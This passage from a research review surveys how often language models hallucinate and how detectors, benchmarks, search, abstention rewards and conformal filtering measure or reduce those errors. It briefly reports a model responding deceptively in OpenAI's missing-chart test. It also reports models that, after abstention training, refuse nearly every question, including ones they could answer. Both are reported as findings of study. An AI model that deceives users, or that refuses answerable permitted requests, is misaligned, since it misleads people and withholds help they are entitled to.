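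A probe with a high score may also be picking up how difficult the question is or what kind of answer the model gave, which an outsider could see too, so the score doesn't prove that the probe has found private knowledge inside the model. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with a classifier that used ten simple features of the visible answer. In the usual setting, where the model writes its own answers, the classifier did at least as well as the probes. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that on standard tests, a probe reading a model's own activations predicted its correctness no better than a probe reading a different model's activations for the same questions. They suspect this is because models agree so often, which could hide a real advantage of reading the model's own activations.

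Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how much a model's activations improve predictions of whether its answers are correct when other information is already available. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added activations to signals from the output, which raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether an identifier exists in a database, the gains were below 0.005, partly because the output signals were already close to perfect. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), adding activations to information from the prompt improved predictions by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

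The second of these papers gives a good reason for the small gain. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses or invents an answer, so its activations must contain some trace of that choice. But whether the answer is true depends on the world, and the network doesn't have to represent that.

Still, a probe can sometimes find information in a network that the model's output doesn't reveal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model has to judge a claim about where it ends up. By design, nobody could tell whether a claim was true from its wording alone. For short paths, a score based on the model's output had an AUROC of 0.59, while a probe reached 0.70. For paths too long for the model to follow, the probe fell to 0.58. In this task, the probe seems to have found a partial calculation that the output did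 not fully use.

Faithfulness errors are easier to detect from outside the model, because the detector can check the answer against the source document. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on the activations of a separate model as it read the text. The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.859 across the task types in RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. A hospital or law firm could therefore check a commercial chatbot's summaries this way without access to the chatbot's activations.

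### Learning to detect falsehoods from examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked what a detector could learn in principle. They adapted Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, in which an adversary reveals the strings of a secret language one by one. Strings outside the language count as false. The detector can check whether the model can produce any given string. After each example, it must judge whether the model can produce anything false, and it succeeds if its judgments eventually become correct and stay correct.

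A detector given only correct examples can succeed exactly when an algorithm could identify the true language from those examples, which is impossible for most lists of candidate languages. If an algorithm can identify the true language, the detector can check the model's output against it. An algorithm could also use a working detector to identify the true language, by testing each candidate as if it were a model's output and rejecting those that contain falsehoods. The examples would rule out candidates that are missing part of the true language.

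The sequences of integers described earlier show why correct examples aren't enough for a detector. Suppose a model can produce every number in the sequence …, 1, 4, 7, 10, 13, …, and the truth is either the whole sequence or the part of it from some number upwards. The adversary reveals 7, 10, 13 and so on. If the truth starts at 7, the model can produce a falsehood, such as 4, so the detector must eventually raise an alarm. The adversary then reveals 4, waits for another alarm, reveals 1, and so on. If this continues forever, the truth is the whole sequence and every alarm was false. If the detector instead stops raising alarms, it is wrong when the truth starts at the lowest number revealed so far.

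Labelled errors remove the problem, because a detector that eventually sees every string correctly labelled "true" or "false" can succeed for any numbered list. It only needs to raise an alarm when it sees a string labelled "false" that the model can produce. Karbasi and colleagues, like Kalavasis and colleagues, see this as support for training with human feedback.

The positive result is weaker than it sounds because it sets no limit on how many labels the detector needs and assumes that all of them are correct. It also concerns whether a model can ever produce a falsehood, not whether a particular answer is false. Ordinary sampling gives every string some probability, so a real chatbot can always produce a falsehood. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could determine if the share of hallucinations exceeds some threshold.

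A detector is trained on labels for only a tiny fraction of possible statements and must generalise to the rest. It can do this only if false answers share a feature that the detector can pick up. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on a mixture of associated and unassociated errors, the AUROC for unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to 0.8, and associated errors remained harder to detect. They recommend combining activations with evidence from outside the model, such as retrieved documents or a fact-checking system.

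## How often do current models fabricate?

Leading models in late 2026 give false answers to roughly 2% to 20% of hard factual questions when they answer from memory. The range is wide mainly because some models abstain when they don't know the answer and others guess. Most tests count every false answer, not only fabrications.

Published rates for a single model can differ even more. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 treated 2.5% of invented bacteria names as real. In OpenAI's test with missing charts, it responded deceptively 9% of the time. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, when the question didn't mention the scoring, it answered 44% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and 49% correctly, so its hallucination rate was 44 ÷ (100 − 49), or 86%.

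The highest of these figures is 34 times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from the task, since noticing that a name is unfamiliar seems easier than recalling an obscure date. Some comes from the prompt, because the bacteria test included instructions on how to respond if a species wasn't real. The 44% and the 86%, however, are calculated from the same answers and differ only in the denominator.

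### What the main tests count as an error

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs AA-Omniscience to test what models can recall without a search engine or other tools. The company's launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An AI agent writes the questions from source texts and people review them (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The current version, v1.1, dates from October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions for it, which each model answers once, in its own words.

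The test reports accuracy, a hallucination rate and a net score. For the hallucination rate, a partial answer counts the same as an abstention. The net score adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and runs from −100 to 100.

Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions, so developers may have trained models on them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. On average, the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public ones, so there is no sign that they had memorised the answers.

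SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of SimpleQA questions, also tests short answers from memory. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.5% of the questions in this set correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.1%. Gemini 3 Pro probably answered most of the rest wrongly, since it rarely abstained on the original SimpleQA.

FACTS is a set of four tests that Google DeepMind designed and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, runs:

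| Part | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Parametric | Answer trivia from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files* |
| Search | Combine facts from several web pages, such as the birth years of three Olympic boxers |
| Multimodal | Answer questions about images, such as the genus of a photographed moth |
| Grounding | Answer from a document in the prompt |

The overall score is the average accuracy across the four parts. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score in December 2025, at 68.8%. The remaining 31.2% is not a hallucination rate, because a model can fail without saying anything false. For example, the multimodal part requires an answer to be complete as well as correct.

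Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, measures faithfulness errors instead. Models on its leaderboard summarise documents, and a detection model checks whether each summary contains anything the document doesn't support. A model can do well there and still know few facts, because the document supplies all the facts it needs. HalluHard, a test by academic researchers, uses conversations with several turns on subjects such as law and medicine. Models must cite references for their claims, and the grader checks whether the references exist and support the claims. An answer can contain many claims, so it has more chances to be wrong than a SimpleQA answer, which might be a single date.

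### How many answers are wrong

People often read a hallucination rate of 50% as meaning that half of a model's answers are false, but the rate leaves out every question the model got right. To get the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, one has to multiply by the share the model didn't get right:

overall error share = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. Together, these figures imply that Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65 of every 100 questions right and about 17 wrong. Gemini 4 Argon had almost the same net score, 46, but a hallucination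 rate of only 4%. It got about 48 of every 100 questions right and about 2 wrong, and abstained on nearly all the others.

The table shows scores on v1.1 for four models. Figures marked with ≈ are calculated from Artificial Analysis's published figures, which are rounded. The last column leaves out partial answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Wrong share of answers given |
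|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | ≈57% | 67 | ≈12 | ≈13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 11% | 54 | ≈4.5 | ≈7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max effort) | ≈65% | 50% | 48 | ≈17 | ≈21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | ≈48% | 4% | 46 | ≈2 | ≈4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This means that when it doesn't answer a question correctly, it gives a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of declining. Its accuracy is second only to Fable 5.2's, so it is between Opus 5.5's 65% and Fable's 79%. It therefore gives between 12 and 20 wrong answers per 100 questions.

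Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it knows more and so has fewer chances to guess. The rate can rise without any new errors. If, in every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more that it now abstains on, its 12 wrong answers would be out of 20 questions it didn't get right instead of 21, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%.

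This quirk also affects the company's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate 5%. The extra correct answer would add 0.10 points for accuracy but subtract 0.14 points for hallucination, so Fable 5.2 would score slightly lower even though it made no more mistakes.

The net score avoids this problem but assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer instead of 1, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would all score in the low to mid 40s. With a penalty of 9, Argon would lead with about 29, followed by Carbon with about 17 and Fable 5.2 with about −29.

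### The trend since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis launched the test, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Claude's hallucination rate was 48%, which works out to about 36 right and 31 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with a score of 13.

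The best score then rose quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 40 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 in its ranking. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Carbon scored 54 on it in October, and Fable 5.2 later scored 67. Compared with the leader a year earlier, Fable 5.2 gives more than twice as many correct answers and fewer than half as many wrong ones, on questions that should be harder.

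Hallucination rates have moved less steadily than net scores. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate for OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. On the new version of the test, the rate then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The hallucination rate of Google's models fell further, but their accuracy also fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% and a net score of 33, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model's successor had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%. Wrong answers fell from about 22 to between 7 and 8 per 100 questions, while correct answers fell from 55 to 50.

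These figures for Argon come from the original version of the test. A month later, on v1.1, the same model at the same effort setting had a rate of 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Version 1.1 removed easy questions, but that can't explain Argon's drop, because models mostly get easy questions right, and removing them should make errors a larger share of what is left. Something else must have changed, whether in the questions, the grading or the model. Until someone explains the difference, the drop from 15% on the original test to 4% on v1.1 shouldn't be read as progress.

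### Size, accuracy and reasoning

Among models available for download, Artificial Analysis finds a strong positive relationship between size and accuracy on AA-Omniscience. But larger models don't reliably guess less. When the benchmark launched, Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was 51%, among the lowest.

Some of the lowest rates belong to tiny models. LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8% on v1.1, and Artificial Analysis recorded 1% for MiniCPM5-1B on the original version, lower than for any large model. Even a model that knows very few of the answers can achieve such a rate by abstaining whenever it doesn't know.

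A more accurate model may still guess more often. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2% on the original test, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. These rates imply that Fable 5.1 gave about two more correct answers and two more wrong answers per 100 questions, so the two models' net scores were level. Carbon is likewise ten points more accurate than Argon and guesses more often. But accuracy and guessing don't have to rise together. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI nearly halved the hallucination rate without losing accuracy.

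All these comparisons are complicated because each model's rate covers only the questions that model failed to get right. For Fable 5.2 this is roughly the hardest fifth of the test, while for Argon it is about half. Fable 5.2 correctly answers some of the questions on which Argon abstains, so its rate excludes them.

More reasoning can make a model guess more. Users can set how much effort a model puts into reasoning before it answers. Carbon's hallucination rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The rate may rise because longer reasoning produces more candidate answers, some of which look good enough to state, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. By contrast, Fable 5.2's wrong answers stay at 12 or 13 per 100 questions between high and maximum effort, while its accuracy rises from 77% to 79%. A published rate is hard to interpret without the effort setting, which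 headlines usually omit.

When Anthropic's safety filters flag a message to a Fable model, the company's software sometimes passes the message to an older model. This happened in about 8% of tasks when Artificial Analysis ran its full set of tests on Fable 5, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. A small part of Fable 5's score therefore reflects answers from Claude Opus 4.8.

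### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

Most people use models inside products that can search the web, so tests of memory alone don't measure the errors users see. AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, are the most widely used example with an outside audit. *The New York Times* commissioned the audit from Oumi, an AI start-up. Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* describes the method and Google's response.

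Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches based on SimpleQA in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Google's AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time in the first round (about 650 failures) and 91% in the second (about 390). In an experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the SimpleQA questions correctly without search.

Google objects that some of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, that Oumi used an AI model as the grader, and that the questions don't resemble what people search for. Wrong reference answers would make the overviews look less accurate than they are, because some correct overviews would be counted as errors. A faulty grader could raise or lower the measured error rate. Because that rate is only 9%, even small problems of either kind would matter. But Google has not published comprehensive accuracy data,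 so there is no better figure than Oumi's.

The third objection matters most for the estimate that made headlines. The audit gives a reasonable estimate of how often the overviews fail on obscure facts, but that rate can't be multiplied by the total number of searches, because not every search produces an overview and a search for a shop's opening hours is unlike a SimpleQA question. The *Times* could write of tens of millions of false answers an hour because Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a tenth of that is 57 million. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, called Google's point about unrepresentative questions "somewhat valid" but defended outside audits as a way to avoid conflicts of interest.

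### Invented bacteria

The test by Münch and colleagues comes closer to measuring fabrication, because it uses invented organisms, about which no true statement exists. The researchers made up 200 species names in four groups of 50. Some were pairs of English words, such as "Amber Field", and others were mock Latin, such as "Solispira lumina". The other two groups combined an invented word with part of a real name, as in "Mycobacterium ferrum", where the genus is real.

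They gave these names to 57 models released between 2023 and 2025 and asked whether the information available on each species was limited, moderate or extensive. The prompt told the models to reply "NA" if the species wasn't real, so any rating counted as a hallucination. GPT-5-nano made one error in 200 names, or 0.5%, while GPT-5 made five and Grok 4 made eight. At the other end, Llama-3.2-3B gave a rating to 92% of the invented species.

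Across all models, 33.6% of the responses were hallucinations. This average depends heavily on which models the researchers included, and many were small or old, so it is a poor guide to how often a current chatbot fabricates. The range is more informative. Given the same prompt and the same permission to decline, some models almost never fabricated and others almost always did.

Prompt wording mattered a great deal for one weak model, Llama-3-8B. With the shortest of three prompts, it accepted 98% of the invented names. A medium-length prompt, which explicitly asked for "NA" when a name wasn't real, lowered this only to 97.5%. The longest prompt, which also defined each level of knowledge in detail, for example by the number of scientific articles, lowered it to 74%.

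A low rate on this test can also come from general caution, because "NA" is always the right answer. When Münch and colleagues asked about real species, GPT-5-nano replied "NA" about twice as often as other models. So its near-perfect score on the invented names probably reflects some general tendency to answer "NA", as well as skill at spotting fakes.

The test also measures only a mild form of fabrication. A model that answers that there is "limited" information about a nonexistent bacterium makes a false claim, but it doesn't describe the organism's shape or its resistance to antibiotics. If the researchers had asked for such details, some models that failed might have abstained, and some that passed might have fabricated an answer.

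### Questions chosen to be difficult

Test designers choose questions that models get wrong, because a test on which every model scores 99% can't rank them. SimpleQA included only questions that had made GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate. This lowers those two models' scores and excludes the easy questions that make up much of ordinary use. Artificial Analysis similarly removes questions from AA-Omniscience when they become too easy. It can keep the error rate high for as long as it can find harder questions, even if models improve.

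An everyday error rate therefore depends on how often people ask questions this hard. Suppose a model gets 17% of such questions wrong, as Opus 5.5 did, and makes no mistakes on easier ones. It will be wrong on about 0.9% of all questions if one in twenty is hard, and on 8.5% if half are. A specialist in tax law could therefore see an error rate ten times as high as a tourist would with the same model.

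Only the companies that run chatbots and search engines can see what people ask, and they publish little about it. Results depend heavily on where the questions come from. GPT-5.2, for example, responded deceptively far more often in the missing-chart test than in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Sap worries particularly about health searches, where errors could endanger people, but points out that these are hard to study without knowing what people type.

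Most of these tests also give every error the same weight, whatever harm it could do, although AA-Omniscience reports results for health and law separately. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and Grok 4 in health, so the model with the best overall score isn't necessarily the safest for a hospital or a law firm. Artificial Analysis runs its main tests mostly in English, and a model that has learned a fact from English text may fail to recall it in a language with less training data.

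## How far can search, checking and training lower the rate, and at what cost?

Search and training can each cut wrong answers by half or more, but neither has brought them close to zero on hard questions. Search also introduces errors of its own, and a model trained to abstain usually withholds some answers that would have been right. Checking works best in fields such as mathematics and software, where a program can reject every false step.

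### From a query to an answer

A system with retrieval turns the user's question into a search query, fetches matching documents, and puts passages from them into the prompt. The model then writes an answer from those passages, often with citations. The fact no longer has to be stored in the model, so the model can give a birthday that appears on a single web page as easily as Einstein's, provided the search finds the page.

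A model that searches before answering can go wrong in the search, the reading or the citation. Suppose a lawyer asks how long a client has to appeal a decision. The search may return the rule for a different court, or a rule that has since changed. If it returns the right rule, the model may overlook an exception in the next paragraph. Or the answer may be correct but cite a page that doesn't mention the deadline, so the lawyer can't confirm it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the lawyer gets a correct answer with a usable citation only about 86% of the time (0.95³).

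Tools that use search can still make many errors. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University (2024) tested early legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that answered from the companies' own legal databases. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but an answer can link to a real case and still misstate what the court decided. These products have since changed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

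A newer test, *HalluHard* (2026), includes legal questions among its 950 conversations, though it covers general-purpose models and not the same products. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate roughly in half, from about 60% of cases to just over 30%. Many of the remaining hallucinations were claims that the cited page didn't support. Hallucinations also became more common later in a conversation, as models built on their earlier mistakes.

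Language models make fewer errors on short factual questions when they can search. Google's AI Overviews, which use search, got 91% of the SimpleQA questions right in Oumi's audit, while Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 72.1% right on SimpleQA Verified without search. The comparison is rough because the systems and question sets differ.

### Why search can produce more wrong answers

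Retrieval can make a model more willing to answer, even when the documents don't contain what it needs. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two small open models with and without retrieved documents on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. Each cell gives the result without retrieval and then with it.

| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
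|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG | 30.6% → 49.0% | 48.1% → 38.4% | 21.3% → 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG | 40.1% → 48.8% | 44.5% → 43.5% | 15.4% → 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue | 10.5% → 12.5% | 64.7% → 73.0% | 24.8% → 14.5% |

With retrieval, the Llama model gave almost nine more correct answers per 100 questions on CRAG but only one fewer wrong answer, because it abstained half as often. On MuSiQue, it gave two more correct answers and eight more wrong ones. Accuracy improved in every row, so a company that looked only at accuracy would have missed the increase in wrong answers on MuSiQue.

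These models are small and old by now, and better models use search results better. In the search part of the FACTS tests, Google DeepMind gave every model the same search tool, and Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The improvement must therefore have come from how the newer model chose its queries and used the results.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because the source doesn't support the claim. Software can catch most failures of the first kind by checking whether a web address works or a case number appears in a court database. Catching the second kind requires a person or another model to read the source.

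When models can search, the main problem with their citations is real pages that don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports written by 14 models. The links generally worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider did worst on whether the page supported the claim. When models searched more, their factual accuracy fell, though the links stayed as good. A reader who finds that a few links lead to relevant pages could therefore easily trust the report too much.

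Published figures for citation quality vary with the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from two tests. In DRBench, a set of 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. DRBench assumes that the cited pages can be retrieved, so it doesn't measure invented web addresses. In DRACO, which draws its 100 tasks from real use of Perplexity's search service, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

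### Rewards for abstaining

A developer can also train a model to abstain by scoring an abstention above a wrong answer and below a right one. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the answers that score above their average.

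Suppose training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model attempts a question four times and gives three wrong answers and one abstention, its average reward is −0.75. The abstention scores above that average, so training makes it more likely. If the model instead gives two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention on another question, the average is 0.25, and training makes abstention less likely. The same reward can therefore teach a model to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong and answer those it usually gets right.

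The table shows how the Llama model did on CRAG, with retrieval, after different kinds of training.

| Reward in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Wrong answers and abstentions both score −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstentions score 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with the abstention reward more than halved the model's wrong answers and increased its correct ones. The second row is a fairer baseline than the model before training, because a developer could have used the same training to maximise accuracy. Compared with that row, the abstention reward led to 20.1 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 3.7 fewer correct ones.

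As developers push for fewer errors, the model loses more correct answers for each error removed. Wei and colleagues also tried scoring abstentions at −0.5 and 0.5. Raising the score from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and lost 1.1 correct ones. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 removed only 3.6 more wrong answers and lost 6.1 correct ones. The model's worst guesses can apparently be separated from its correct answers quite well, but abstaining beyond those removes more correct answers than errors.

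Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, found a much worse trade-off on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. After training with a score of 0.3 for abstaining, it got 48.0% right and 10.3% wrong, so it lost almost one correct answer for every error it avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

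### Training that teaches a model to refuse everything

In the same study, a smaller model, Granite, learned to abstain on every question when each abstention scored 0.3. It had originally answered 46.8% of questions correctly. At that accuracy, answering every question scores about −0.06 on average, which is worse than abstaining on all of them. Granite could have scored higher still by answering only the questions it was likely to get right, but it didn't learn to do so.

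*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can make a model stop answering even questions it would get right. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers the model's general tendency to answer, whether or not it can solve the question. The training signal on this tendency is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. At that point, the signal is too weak to teach the model to resume answering the questions it can solve.

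Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but this may not prevent such a collapse. Che and colleagues prove that the pull from this penalty contains the same factor, so it fades at the same time. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so a developer watching the training curve sees improvement. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters took no more than ten training steps to stop answering questions that it could still solve.

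*KARL* (2026) also reports that fixed rewards for correct answers, abstentions and errors can trap a model in excessive abstention early in training, but Wei and colleagues' models kept answering under such rewards. Still, abstention training needs tests on subjects outside the training data. As one comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" to questions it had failed in all of 256 attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the fine-tuned model abstained 91.3% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with TruthRL got 84.6% right.

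Che and colleagues propose that the model always answer and report its confidence, and that the deployer's software withhold answers when the confidence is below some threshold. A suitable penalty for the confidence report is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and reports 0.7, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The expected penalty would be 0.30 if it reported 1 and 0.25 if it reported 0.5. The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right.

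### Training a model to meet a stated accuracy

How cautious a model should be depends on the use, and retraining it for each one would be expensive. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to train one model to follow whatever confidence threshold the prompt stated, but the model abstained about as often at every threshold. Training the model to report its confidence worked better. A model with four billion parameters, trained on mathematics, was about as well calibrated on SimpleQA as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

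*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with stated thresholds to GRPO's usual practice of dividing each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a model abstains three times and gives one wrong answer. The penalty for the error is 1 point at a 50% target and 9 points at a 90% target. After the division, the wrong answer gets −1.73 in both cases, so the model learns nothing about the difference in penalty. Without the division, the values are −0.75 and −6.75.

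Removing the division and scaling down the largest penalties during training made the model respond to the target. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a four-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from about 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. By these figures, it gave roughly 14 fewer correct answers and 16 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

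The method works much better for mathematics than for obscure facts. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, accuracy generally met or exceeded the target. On SimpleQA Verified, the larger of the two trained models fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points, about as much as a model trained only for accuracy. It got only 8.3% of these questions right when it had to answer all of them, so it had few correct answers to select. It still avoided enough errors to score better overall than the model trained only for accuracy.

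### What Google has disclosed about Gemini 4 Argon

Google doesn't appear to have explained how it achieved Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) deals mainly with misuse and loss of control, and has about a page on model training as a safety measure. Artificial Analysis, which measured the rate, doesn't explain it either.

The scores would fit some form of abstention training. Compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Argon gave about 5 fewer correct answers and about 14 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, a better trade-off than Jha and colleagues found. Argon also averaged 62,000 output tokens per task across Artificial Analysis's main set of tests, compared with 27,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Argon may use some of these tokens to check its answers, but the token counts don't show whether it does.

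### Coverage, risk and the price of a lower error rate

A deployer can also leave the model unchanged and withhold its least reliable answers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In Wei and colleagues' experiment on CRAG, training the Llama model to abstain lowered its coverage from 92% to 76% and its risk from 47% to 26%.

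Even a perfect detector would have to reduce coverage. If a model gets a share m of questions wrong and the deployer wants a risk of at most a, the system must withhold at least

(m − a)/(1 − a)

of its answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) attributes this bound to Kotte, who proved it for methods that make no assumptions about the distribution of questions. A perfect detector would withhold only wrong answers. With m = 30% and a = 10%, it would withhold 22.2 of every 100 answers, leaving 7.8 errors among 77.8 answers, which is 10%. For a risk of 1%, it would have to withhold 29.3.

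Real systems also withhold correct answers. The medical model trained by Jha and colleagues got about 18% of the questions it answered wrong, down from 32.5% for the original model. A perfect detector of wrong answers could have reached the same error rate by withholding 18% of the original model's answers, but the trained model abstained on 41% of the questions.

Some guarantees limit wrong answers as a share of all questions instead of as a share of the questions answered. Suppose a system receives 100 questions, answers 20 and gets 8 of them wrong. Its error rate over all questions is 8%, which meets a 10% target, but 40% of its answers are wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that the error rate among answered questions is more useful, since a user can see whether the system has answered. A buyer should find out which rate the seller guarantees.

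### How conformal methods guarantee an error rate

Conformal prediction uses past cases with known correct answers, called calibration cases, to choose a cut-off that limits the error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto adapted it to long answers from language models. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) describes the steps. The following example applies them to 99 calibration cases with a target error rate of 10%.

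The developer has the model answer 99 questions like those users will ask, and splits each answer into separate claims. The developer then scores how trustworthy each claim is, from 0 to 1, using a measure such as the model's own confidence or semantic entropy. Experts mark which claims are false. Each answer's number is the highest score of any false claim in it, or 0 if it has none. For example, if an answer's claims score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, and only the one scoring 0.70 is false, the answer's number is 0.70, because the system would have to delete every claim scoring 0.70 or less to remove the false one.

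The developer sorts the 99 numbers from smallest to largest. For n cases and a target error rate of α, the cut-off is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the developer uses the 90th smallest number. If that number is 0.82, the system deletes from future answers every claim that scores 0.82 or less.

A new answer also has such a number, but its value is unknown. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, the number is no higher than the cut-off, so the system deletes every false claim. The new answer therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims after filtering.

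The guarantee holds however bad the trust scores are, but bad scores make the answers less useful. If many false claims have high scores, the cut-off will be high, and the system will delete most of the true claims as well. In the example with four claims, a cut-off of 0.82 removes the false claim but also the true one that scored 0.40. The system will delete many more true claims if the model states misconceptions with high confidence.

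Stricter targets need more calibration cases. A target of 1% needs at least 99 cases, and with exactly 99 the cut-off is the highest of the 99 numbers. With fewer cases, the system can guarantee 1% only by deleting everything. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases, and experts must check the claims in each one.

Deleting claims can also break an argument. If a system removes the third step of a calculation, the fourth may no longer follow. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a version that keeps a claim only if it also keeps the claims it depends on. This requires correct information about which claims depend on which, which may not be available.

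### When the guarantee fails

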